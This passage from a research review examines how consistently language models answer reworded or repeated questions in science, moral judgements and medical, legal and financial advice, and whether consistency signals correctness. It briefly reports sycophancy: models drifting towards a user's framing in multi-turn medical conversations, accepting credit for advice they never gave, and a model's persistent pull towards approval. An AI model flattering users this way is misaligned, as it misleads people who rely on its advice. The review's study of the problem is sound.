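De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, conclude the opposite, that larger models are more fragile. They gave seven models 19 scientific problems in eight versions each, including the original. Their scoring program measured how similar each written solution was to a reference solution. A response counted as stable if changing the problem changed this score by less than 0.05. The table compares the three model families tested in two sizes.

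| Family and sizes | Stable responses, smaller | Stable responses, larger | Average score change, smaller | Average score change, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4, 70 and 405 billion | 50.7% | 67.1% | 0.086 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 30 and 235 billion | 79.6% | 69.7% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| gpt-oss, 20 and 120 billion | 27.0% | 64.5% | 0.211 | 0.143 |

The larger model had a higher share of stable responses in two of the three families, but its average change in score was smaller only in gpt-oss. The claim that size makes models more fragile is based mainly on Qwen3, and even there the gap is about 15 of 152 responses.

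The scoring is a bigger problem, because a correct solution in unusual words can score as less similar to the reference, while a wrong final number may hardly change the score. De Zarzà and colleagues ran each version only once, at temperature 0.7, so chance could also have changed the scores. One version added a contrast with another scenario, which they acknowledge does not strictly preserve the meaning. They also cut off replies at 1,024 tokens, which may have been too few for models that reason at length. In Parikh's test, reasoning models used up 512 tokens before answering even yes or no.

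The conflict with Faghih's result arises mostly because one study checked whether answers were right and the other checked whether solutions resembled a reference text. Correctness is much closer to what a user cares about, and the study that measured it supports a benefit from model size, at least up to 14 billion parameters.

That benefit may not apply to every kind of wording effect. Among the ten recent models in Huang's study, neither size nor release date predicted which were pulled most strongly towards particular answers.

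### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Faghih and colleagues found that turning on reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent, though considerable inconsistency remained.

The benefit of reasoning models was much smaller for moral verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts, compared with 22 to 28% for ordinary models on the unaltered posts. They attribute these changes to different instructions, such as asking for the explanation before the verdict, so the figures don't measure how often the models would change their verdicts if a user reworded a story.

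The two groups also consist of different models, so the fairest comparison is within a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under three sets of instructions in 69.2% of cases with reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so in 61.3% of cases, and V3, the model it is based on, in 58.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored nearly 20 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1, but these models differ in more than reasoning.

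The results for maths and moral verdicts are compatible. Working through a calculation can help the model reach the same number from two wordings, and it may catch a mistake on the way. A quarrel with no clear culprit has no such answer, and each new line of reasoning can take the model in a different direction. Huang likewise found that reasoning changed the pulls towards particular answers without reliably removing them. GPT-5.6-Luna's pull towards approval persisted at every level of reasoning tested.

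The models' written reasoning also gives some support to the near-tie explanation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for places where a model reconsidered its first view or tested it against the facts. Where this happened under all three sets of instructions, the verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where it never happened. When one model rechecked its view of a post, the others usually did too. This suggests that close cases prompt both more rechecking and more changes of verdict, so the rechecking itself probably didn't cause the disagreement.

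## Advice on health, law and money

A request for advice usually describes the person's situation, so it is hard to reword without changing what it implies about their symptoms, contract or savings. Several of the best-known experiments on advice changed more than the wording, and one on legal questions didn't change the wording at all.

### An early test with security advice

Chen, Arunasalam and Celik tested ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 122 common misconceptions about computer security and privacy (*Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, 2023). They ran the tests on 14 and 15 March 2023. One misconception was that websites using HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, are trustworthy. Each question began "I've heard of this claim" and ended "Is it true?" Two of the researchers labelled each reply as supporting the claim, partly supporting it, rejecting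 it or taking no position.

For each claim, the researchers collected five answers to the same wording and five to different wordings (the original and four paraphrases). Bard took the same stance in all five answers on 85% of the claims when the wording stayed the same, but on only 56% when it varied. For ChatGPT, the figures were 71% and 55%. Bard's lead over ChatGPT therefore shrank from 14 percentage points to one when the wording varied.

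Some of these inconsistencies were mild. A chatbot that rejected a claim four times and took no position the fifth was counted as changing its stance. A few paraphrases also altered the claim. One original claim says that an infected file "can't do any harm" if left unopened, while a paraphrase of it says only that the speaker won't come to harm. These flaws seem too small to explain a drop of nearly 30 points for Bard. But both chatbots are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

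### Opposite questions about the same evidence

Medical questions allow a stricter test, because researchers can supply the evidence that the answer should rest on. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With each question, the model received the abstracts of the trials in one review by Cochrane, which summarises medical trials. It had to base a short answer on those abstracts, of which there were about five on average.

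The test used 6,614 pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair were about the same treatment but had opposite framing. Some pairs were direct, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Others asked whether the treatment was safe or dangerous, or mentioned a friend's good or bad experience with it. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer as meaning that the treatment raised, lowered or did not change the medical outcome, or that its effect was uncertain. Two answers agreed if they were in the same category. To measure how often answers to an identical question disagreed, the researchers also collected two answers to each positive question.

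| Questions | Agreement, identical wording | Agreement, opposite framing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 points |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Conversations with four user messages | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |
| Plain-language questions | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 points |

Answers to oppositely framed questions disagreed 28.0% of the time, while answers to the same question repeated word for word disagreed 23.8% of the time. Framing therefore added 4.2 percentage points, and about 85% of the conflicts would be expected without any change in wording. If a patient asks both ways and gets two different answers, the framing is usually not the cause.

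Both rates probably overstate how often the advice conflicted. "The trials found no difference" and "the trials leave the effect unclear" fall into different categories, but a patient might well act on them the same way. The judge also makes mistakes. It was right only 67% of the time on a related but harder task with known answers, and no one systematically checked its decisions in this study. Random mistakes would make the gap between the two rates look smaller than it is. However, an answer to "How ineffective is X for Y?" may repeat the word "ineffective", and if that repetition swayed the judge, the gap would look larger.

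The 85% estimate is also approximate because Yun and colleagues repeated only the positively worded questions. As the earlier calculation showed, a clean comparison requires repeating both wordings.

Some of the extra disagreement may be reasonable. In one pair, the first question is whether studies show that a treatment is good for a condition, and the second is whether studies show that it is harmful. The answer to both can be yes. An answer about harms may focus on side effects and leave it unclear whether the treatment works, and the judge would then record a different conclusion.

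### When the user keeps pressing

Framing had a larger effect in conversations. In the positive version, the user first asks how effective the treatment is, then says that a friend did well on it and that many people praise it online. In the third message, the user decides they should get the treatment and asks, "that's safe right?" In the fourth, the user thanks the model and promises to proceed "as you recommended". In the negative version, the friend did badly, and the user concludes that the treatment is dangerous and promises to avoid it.

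In these conversations, opposite framing lowered agreement by 7.7 points, compared with 3.0 for single questions. The gap generally grew with each message, except for GPT-5.1 and one of the medical models. Repeat disagreement still accounted for about three quarters of the conflicts.

The two conversations are far from paraphrases, since they contain different reports and plans. A model could reasonably say more about risks to a user about to start a treatment. But a friend's experience does not change the results of clinical trials, and the judge's question was about the direction of those results. The fourth message also credits the model with advice it may never have given, so a good reply would correct the user instead of accepting the thanks. The growing gap therefore looks at least partly like sycophancy.

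Plain language made no detectable difference to agreement. Yun and colleagues used a model to simplify the medical terms, then reviewed the results with a doctor and a health communication expert. A question about radiotherapy and chemotherapy for uterine carcinosarcoma became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?"

This doesn't mean a patient and a doctor would get the same answer. The researchers compared positive with negative questions within each style, but not plain questions with technical ones. The abstracts also identified the treatment, whereas if a patient typed only "treatment after surgery", the model would have to guess which treatment they meant.

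### Symptoms in the patient's own words

The way a patient talks may matter more when the model has to diagnose the illness from the patient's story alone. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, took 1,000 cases from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. A Gemini model retold each case in the voices of a clinician, a patient under strain from money and work, and a patient who talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms through metaphors.

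To keep the facts the same, the researchers had a separate model check that each retelling included every fact from the original, and they replaced those that failed. This model did not see the instructions for writing the retellings. Three doctors then read 300 of the retellings and found no missing or altered facts.

Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered the questions. On average, they chose the right option in 63.5% of cases written in the clinical voice, 54.6% of those with money and work worries, and 53.1% of those with family and metaphors. They gave 26% more wrong answers to the patients' versions than to the clinical one, and all 12 models did worse on both patients' versions.

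In one case, a patient has frontotemporal dementia, and the clinical version notes "no hallucinations". In another version, the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of 11 models gave the right diagnosis for the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia for the patient's version. Visual hallucinations are typical of that disease, so these models seem to have based their answer on the mention of phantoms without accounting for the "not".

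Disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt can't easily explain the lower accuracy, because it would turn wrong answers into right ones about as readily as the reverse, and the models always took the most likely token. The cause of the drop is harder to identify, since the retellings differ in much more than style. The clinical versions average 117 words, and the patients' versions 261 and 301. Nearly all clinical versions give the patient's age as a number, but only about half of the others do. The patients' versions also add details, such as a home remedy. Depending on which of three models was the judge, 79 to 94% of the patients' versions contain at least one addition that could matter medically, compared with 23 to 61% of the clinical versions.

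Such additions mean the retellings are not strict paraphrases, because a remedy or an exposure could point to a different diagnosis. Singh and colleagues therefore looked at cases with smaller differences. Among 106 questions where both patients' versions stated the age and added at most one relevant detail each, accuracy was still 6.5 points lower than for the clinical voice. In 84 cases, the Gemini model had pasted the entire original text after the patient's story about money and work, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower.

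So missing facts probably don't explain the whole drop. The rest could come from the patient's voice or from a difference in temperature. The researchers generated the clinical versions at a temperature of 0.25 and the others at 0.90, and the higher setting could make the text more erratic. They did not make a neutral retelling at the higher temperature and the same length, which would have separated the two explanations.

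The exact cause may matter less to a patient than to a researcher, since real accounts of illness are often long and mix symptoms with other worries. But a language model wrote the test accounts, and the doctors rated the third voice as the least realistic. The tested models are also much smaller than the leading chatbots. The larger ones showed no smaller drop, although 12 models are too few to rule out a modest benefit from size.

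### Typos, capitals and colourful language

Smaller edits give clearer evidence about the effect of style. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested nine changes to patients' messages, which came from a set of invented cancer cases and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each version three times at temperature 0.7. A small Llama model then labelled whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get further clinical resources.

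The 7 to 9% shift that studies often cite for treatment recommendations applies only to advice about managing at home. The other two kinds of advice changed less. The table shows the increase in changed recommendations, in percentage points, compared with running the original message again.

| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Clinical resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| More colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
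| More uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The two largest shifts are also the easiest to justify. A patient who describes a pain more dramatically may be in more pain, and one who sounds unsure about a symptom gives weaker evidence of it. Swapping the patient's gender can also change the medical facts. Gourabathina and colleagues left out conditions that affect only one sex, but sex can change the likelihood of a diagnosis even for diseases that both men and women get.

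Extra spaces and capital letters carry no information about a patient's health, yet they altered advice about managing at home by 5 to 6 points more than repeating the original message did. These changes keep every word of the message, so they meet the definition of a strict paraphrase better than most rewordings do. This result is probably the best evidence in this group of health studies that form alone can change practical advice, at least in models from 2023 and 2024.

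Where doctors' answers were available for comparison, the edits raised the rate of mistaken advice to manage at home by roughly 4 percentage points on average. A small Llama model classified both these answers and the repeats, so its mistakes should largely cancel out.

A second experiment used about 1,300 diagnostic cases, mostly from exams, some of them presented as conversations. Editing the cases lowered accuracy by around 7 points on average, and very different edits had similar effects. In the written cases, for example, accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the researchers added extra spaces and by 8.5 when they removed the patient's gender. These similar drops may mean that familiarity with the original wording had helped the models, as with the school maths problems. If so, the results overstate how much such edits would affect accuracy on a new patient's message.

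### What people leave out

All of these tests start from a complete description, but real users decide what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

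When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models' answers included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, this fell to between 66 and 73%. The participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, which was worse than the control group. Participants with a chatbot chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

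Much of this failure is unrelated to paraphrasing. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the information needed. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. If one user writes that a headache came on suddenly and another leaves this out, a model that gives them different advice isn't being inconsistent, because they have given it different information. Its mistake, if any, is failing to ask for the missing details, which a perfectly consistent model could also do.

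Bean and colleagues found one case that looks like inconsistency. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. A model's advice to one was to lie down in a dark room, which could have been fatal in real life, and its advice to the other was to seek emergency care. The researchers call this an extreme case. They did not run either message again, so the opposite advice could have come from chance or from the small differences in wording.

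### One legal case, twenty answers

A language model can reverse its legal opinion by chance alone. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) chose 500 cases from US federal appeals courts in which one judge had disagreed with the majority. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names. The researchers then asked three models to reason step by step about who should win, repeating each question 20 times in the same words at temperature 0.

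The researchers call a model unstable on a question unless all 20 of its answers favour the same party. The share of unstable questions is therefore much larger than the chance that two people who each ask once will get opposite answers. If 19 answers favour one party and one favours the other, two answers picked at random conflict 10% of the time. If the answers split ten to ten, they conflict 53% of the time. Multiplying these figures by the share of unstable questions gives the lowest and highest possible rates at which two answers to the same question conflict across the data.

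| Model | Unstable questions | Repeat disagreement between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 1–6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4–23% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 5–27% |

On many questions, only a few of the 20 answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 differed, so their true rates are probably well below the upper limits. The o1 model was unstable on 14 of 50 questions, even though users can't set its temperature below 1. This suggests o1 was steadier than GPT-4o, but the sample is small.

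These rates describe hard cases, on which appeals judges disagreed. A question about the notice period in a standard lease would presumably produce much less disagreement. But difficulty for judges does not fully explain which cases were unstable. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Most near-ties were therefore specific to one model, and a lawyer could not spot them just by judging how hard the case was.

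A legal expert who read pairs of opposing answers found no unsound analysis in either answer. The model had just weighed the arguments differently. The issue in one case was whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and models upheld the restriction in some runs and rejected it in others. This kind of inconsistency is hard for a client to detect, because each answer looks like competent advice when read alone.

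### Is the trampoline landscaping?

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of wording rather than repetition. Legal disputes often depend on how ordinary people would understand a word in a law or contract. In one US case, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installed an in-ground trampoline, and a child was later hurt on it. Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and discussed their answers in his opinion.

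Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes, asking the same question in nine forms. The simplest was whether the policyholder "is covered by the insurance—yes or no". In others, they reversed the order of the options, inserted "not", offered two lettered statements, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. They compared the probabilities of the possible first tokens instead of sampling an answer, so chance did not affect the result.

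Out of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict for all nine forms of the question. The test is harsh, because one differing answer out of nine is enough for a conflict, and one of the forms asks whether the model disagrees that John is not covered. Many people would also stumble over that question. The human participants in an earlier study of the same disputes answered only a simple version, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been across all nine.

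The choice of models also lowers the score. Several were small, and some had been trained only to continue text, not to answer questions. Three gave the same answer to the simple question in all 138 disputes, which leads to contradictions when the question is negated.

GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine forms in 68 of the 138 disputes. Its published results imply that two randomly chosen forms produced the same verdict about 69% of the time. That is poor for a yes-or-no question, since two coin tosses would agree half the time.

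A fairer measure leaves out the four most troublesome forms. Across all the models, the remaining five led to a unanimous verdict in 33% of cases. These five still include a negated question, so part of the conflict comes from the trouble with negation that Ahn and Yin suspected in their test of reversed questions. The results are reason enough not to rely on a single answer from models of this generation about what a contract means. It is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 would do the same, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the others are mostly much smaller than today's chatbots.

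### The same investor on a different day

The best evidence on financial advice comes from current models, but it concerns a change in the user's answer rather than in the question. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) took 800 households from a US survey that interviewed the same people in 2007 and 2009. Both times, the survey asked how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from "substantial" risk to none. Among all 3,712 households where the same person answered twice, 41% gave a different answer the second time.

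The researchers gave seven models a profile of each household with its age, education, income and wealth, and asked what percentage of its financial assets should be in stocks. They then changed only the risk answer, from the person's 2007 answer to their 2009 answer. For the first 200 households, they also ran each prompt twice. The table shows the average change in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points.

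| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

For someone with $50,000 to invest, a change of 30 percentage points moves $15,000 into or out of stocks. These models were quite steady in the usual sense, since they gave nearly the same advice when they received the same profile again.

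A client who changes their answer to a question about financial risk is giving the model new information, not rephrasing the old. Somebody who will take no risk should get different advice from somebody who will take a lot. But the answer is an unreliable measure of what the person wants. People may answer differently because of their mood or something they read that morning, and an adviser that follows the answer closely will then recommend a different portfolio. Clients who answer only once don't see how much the advice would have varied.

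How closely should an adviser follow the answer? Bakshi and colleagues use a standard method from the theory of psychological tests. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, which they take as the share of the variation that reflects people's real attitudes. The facts in the profile, such as age and wealth, predict 0.21 of the variation. That leaves 0.79 that the facts don't predict, of which 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 reflects real attitudes. So the part of an answer that departs from what the facts suggest deserves a weight of

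(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33.

Suppose the facts suggest level 2 on the four-level scale and the client answers 3. The best estimate of the client's attitude is then about 2.33, a third of a level above what the facts suggest. GPT-6 Luna changed its advice by 28 points for each level, so if it discounted the client's answer this way, its advice would change by about 9 points.

The models showed little sign of discounting the risk answer for possible unreliability. Five of the seven responded to it about as strongly whether or not the researchers told them it was very reliable. The two Claude models were more cautious when they weren't told. The researchers estimated that the changes in advice were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as they would have been with proper discounting.

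That estimate depends on how much of the change between 2007 and 2009 was error. The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people may have had good reason to become more careful. If the true reliability of the answer were 0.68 instead of 0.47, the changes would be 1.4 to 1.8 times too large, and at 0.8 the advice of Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right. But the crisis cannot explain all of the change. In a Swiss and German study, 171 people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and more than a third changed their rating by at least two points within six months, with no crisis in between. The difference between their two ratings changed the models' advice by 11 to 18 points on average, about as much as the answers given two years apart did.

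Bakshi and colleagues also rewrote the instructions in three ways, for instance by having clients describe themselves in the first person. This changed the average effect of the risk answer by at most 2.5 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on one prompt. The advice could still be inconsistent under paraphrase, because a rewording could raise every recommendation by ten points without changing the effect of the risk answer. The study does not report how much each household's recommended share changed between versions of the prompt.

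## Whether a consistent answer is a correct one

When a question has only one correct answer, such as the date of a treaty, two contradictory answers prove that the model made at least one mistake. They don't show which answer is wrong, and both may be. This reasoning doesn't apply to all advice, since two different recommendations for the same investor can both be reasonable.

Agreement between a model's answers proves much less than contradiction does, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions in two wordings each and contradicts itself on 20 of them. At least 20 of its 200 answers must be wrong, so its accuracy is at most 90%. On each of the other 80 questions, both answers could be right or both could be wrong, so the model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

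Agreement between a model's answers to different wordings of a question is stronger evidence that they are correct when the model's errors are random than when it repeats the same error. For example, two models might each reliably answer 60% of a set of questions correctly, however they are worded. On the rest, the first model picks at random for each wording from ten plausible answers, one of which is right. Its answers to two wordings agree 64% of the time, and 94% of the answers that agree are right. The second model has learned a single false answer to each of the remaining questions, so its answers always agree, but only 60% of them are right.

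### Disagreement as a warning

Some methods for detecting invented answers assume that these answers vary when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) look for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked repeatedly what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

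Farquhar and colleagues' method collects ten answers to one question and groups those that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, which is high when the answers have many different meanings. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the average AUROC was 0.79. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

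Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, change the context instead, by putting an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question. For instance, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about a record by the singer Rosalía. They then compare 30 answers to this version with 30 answers to the question alone. Their consistency score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers.

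The study tested 26 models, 16 of them on all six benchmarks and the other ten only on high school statistics. Models tended to be right on questions where the added sentence changed their answers little. The table gives the average AUROC for the 16 models, with two simpler measures for comparison.

| Benchmark | Added sentence | Exact repeats | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
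| Long factual answers (FActScore) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| High school statistics (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Consistency is a strong indicator of correctness in arithmetic but a nearly useless one in statistics, where Wu and colleagues found a cluster of questions that models consistently got wrong. The rank correlation between consistency and correctness was 0.64 on SimpleQA and 0.62 on FActScore.

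Even a fairly good warning sign can miss many mistakes. Most of the models' answers on SimpleQA were wrong, so even among the stable answers, only about 39% were right, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs for stability.

The added sentence improved on exact repeats by only 0.02 to 0.08. The score is defined so that disagreement among repeats doesn't lower it, since a model that splits its answers evenly between two options in both conditions would score 1. But with 30 answers per condition, chance differences between the conditions can lower the score of a model whose answers vary a lot. Some of the score's success may therefore come from repeat disagreement.

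### Mistakes that repeat

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025), an early version of their repetition study, reports how often stable answers were right. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question ten times in the same words and called a model "sure" if it chose the same option at least nine times. Some of the results for general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and medicine (MedQA) are below.

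| Model, benchmark and temperature | Accuracy, all answers | Questions with a "sure" answer | Accuracy, "sure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU-Redux, 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Redux, 0.3 | 59.0% | 53% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Redux, 1.0 | 42.8% | 11% | 94% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, MedQA, 0.7 | 70.1% | 60% | 79% |
| BioMistral-7B, MedQA, 0.3 | 37.1% | 75% | 34% |

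For Llama-3-8B, a stable answer was more likely to be correct, especially at temperature 1, where the same answer rarely came up nine times unless the model gave it a high probability. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, stability was little help in identifying correct answers, because nearly all its answers were stable, whether right or wrong. BioMistral-7B's stable answers were correct slightly less often than its answers overall, although its developers had trained it on medical texts.

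Pinhanez and colleagues also found that models that were more accurate overall tended to be more accurate on their stable answers, with correlations of 0.70 on MMLU-Redux and 0.91 on MedQA at temperature 0.3. The correlation is partly automatic, because the two accuracies must be nearly equal when almost all of a model's answers are stable. The finding also means that a user learns more from knowing how accurate a model is on a subject than from seeing it repeat an answer.

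Stronger models can also give consistent answers that are often wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, asking each question 50 times. On the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Ding notes that a few questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make the true error rate somewhat lower.

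Some of this agreement depended on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across all the orders for only 56% of the questions. Changing a question's form can therefore expose a weak answer that 50 exact repeats would not.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied consistent errors, which a model repeated in its answer at temperature 0 and in all 15 random samples. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance. The low second figure is expected, because the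 researchers selected those errors for having no variation in meaning. But methods that don't rely on repeated answers, including one that uses the model's internal activity, also did worse on the consistent errors.

A stable answer from a larger model can still be more likely to be right than one from a smaller model, because larger models also give more stable right answers. But a larger share of the errors they do make are stable, so repeating the question can't reveal them.

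Reasoning similarly makes models wrong less often but makes their wrong answers more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, collecting eight answers per problem. With reasoning on, more than half of the answers were wrong on 14% of problems, compared with 37% with it off. But in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. The increase also appeared among only the problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so harder unsolved problems don't fully explain it.

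### The "consistency dilemma"

In their medical case study, Mancoridis and Hitzig (*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, 2026) found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat errors that doctors had confirmed. This looks like the opposite of Wu's result.

The researchers call a model consistent if it endorses its own work. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then solves the new question. In others, it gives an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid. The researchers ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. None of the tests involves asking the same question in two wordings.

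The case study compared these scores with the models' known medical mistakes across 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, adjusting for accuracy on exam questions. The coefficient for self-agreement was 1.116, so the odds of repeating a mistake were about three times as high (e^1.116 ≈ 3.05) for a model with perfect self-agreement as for one whose self-agreement was no better than chance.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The relation holds between models, so the 440 pairs are little more than ten independent observations, and the p-value of 0.036 is fragile. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66). The relation also became much weaker when the researchers left out one test, in which a model endorses an answer that rests on incomplete reasoning. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could score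 well on many of these tests and also overlook a missing safety warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge they have not separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

The two findings don't conflict, because Wu and colleagues asked which of a model's answers are more likely to be right, while Mancoridis and Hitzig asked which models make more mistakes. Both results could hold even if the two studies had measured consistency in the same way, as these invented figures for 100 questions show.

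| Model | Stable answers | Right among stable | Unstable answers | Right among unstable | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 63 (70%) | 10 | 2 (20%) | 65 |
| B | 60 | 54 (90%) | 40 | 20 (50%) | 74 |

In both models, consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones, but the more consistent model makes more mistakes. Consistency is therefore not a substitute for accuracy when choosing between models.

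### Right answers that give way

A model can also answer a question correctly every time and still change its answer easily when the prompt is misleading. *Illusions of Confidence?* took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context, which reduced accuracy to 33.8%. In one case, the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but switched to Jacob Palis when the prompt showed other agents agreeing on that name.

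The researchers suspected that a fact is more secure when the model also knows related facts. For each target question they prepared about eight neighbouring ones, such as questions about a person's wider career. The neighbour-consistency score is

p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is the share of right answers to the target question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. If a model always answers the target correctly, and gets four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 50% and 20% of the time, the score is 0.1^(1/4) ≈ 0.56.

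The models started with perfect or near-perfect accuracy on every question in the main test. When the prompt showed other agents giving a wrong answer or discussing a misleading alternative, accuracy fell more on facts in the bottom 35% by this score than on those in the top 35%. The standard Qwen3 model dropped 28.8 points on the bottom group and 17.6 on the top group, and its reasoning version dropped 22.6 and 11.3. The gap was also about 10 points for the other two models.

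This supports the idea that isolated facts are easier to dislodge, but it can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Calculating the score requires knowing the correct answer to every question, and the test covered only facts that the models already knew.

### What a user can infer from asking again

If a model is usually right, a conflicting answer to a reworded question typically lowers the chance that its first answer was right by more than a matching answer raises it. As an invented example, suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and that when the question is reworded, it repeats 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The chance that the first answer was right then rises from 80% to 86% if the two answers agree, and falls to 33% if they conflict. If the model instead repeated 90% of its wrong answers, agreement would raise the chance to only 81%.

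The second question should go in a new chat, have the same meaning as the first and give no hint of the answer the user expects. On all six benchmarks in Wu's comparison, agreement across paraphrases predicted correctness slightly less well than agreement across exact repeats. The researchers attribute this partly to paraphrases that changed the meaning. But exact repeats can miss near-ties between answers, so neither check fully replaces the other.

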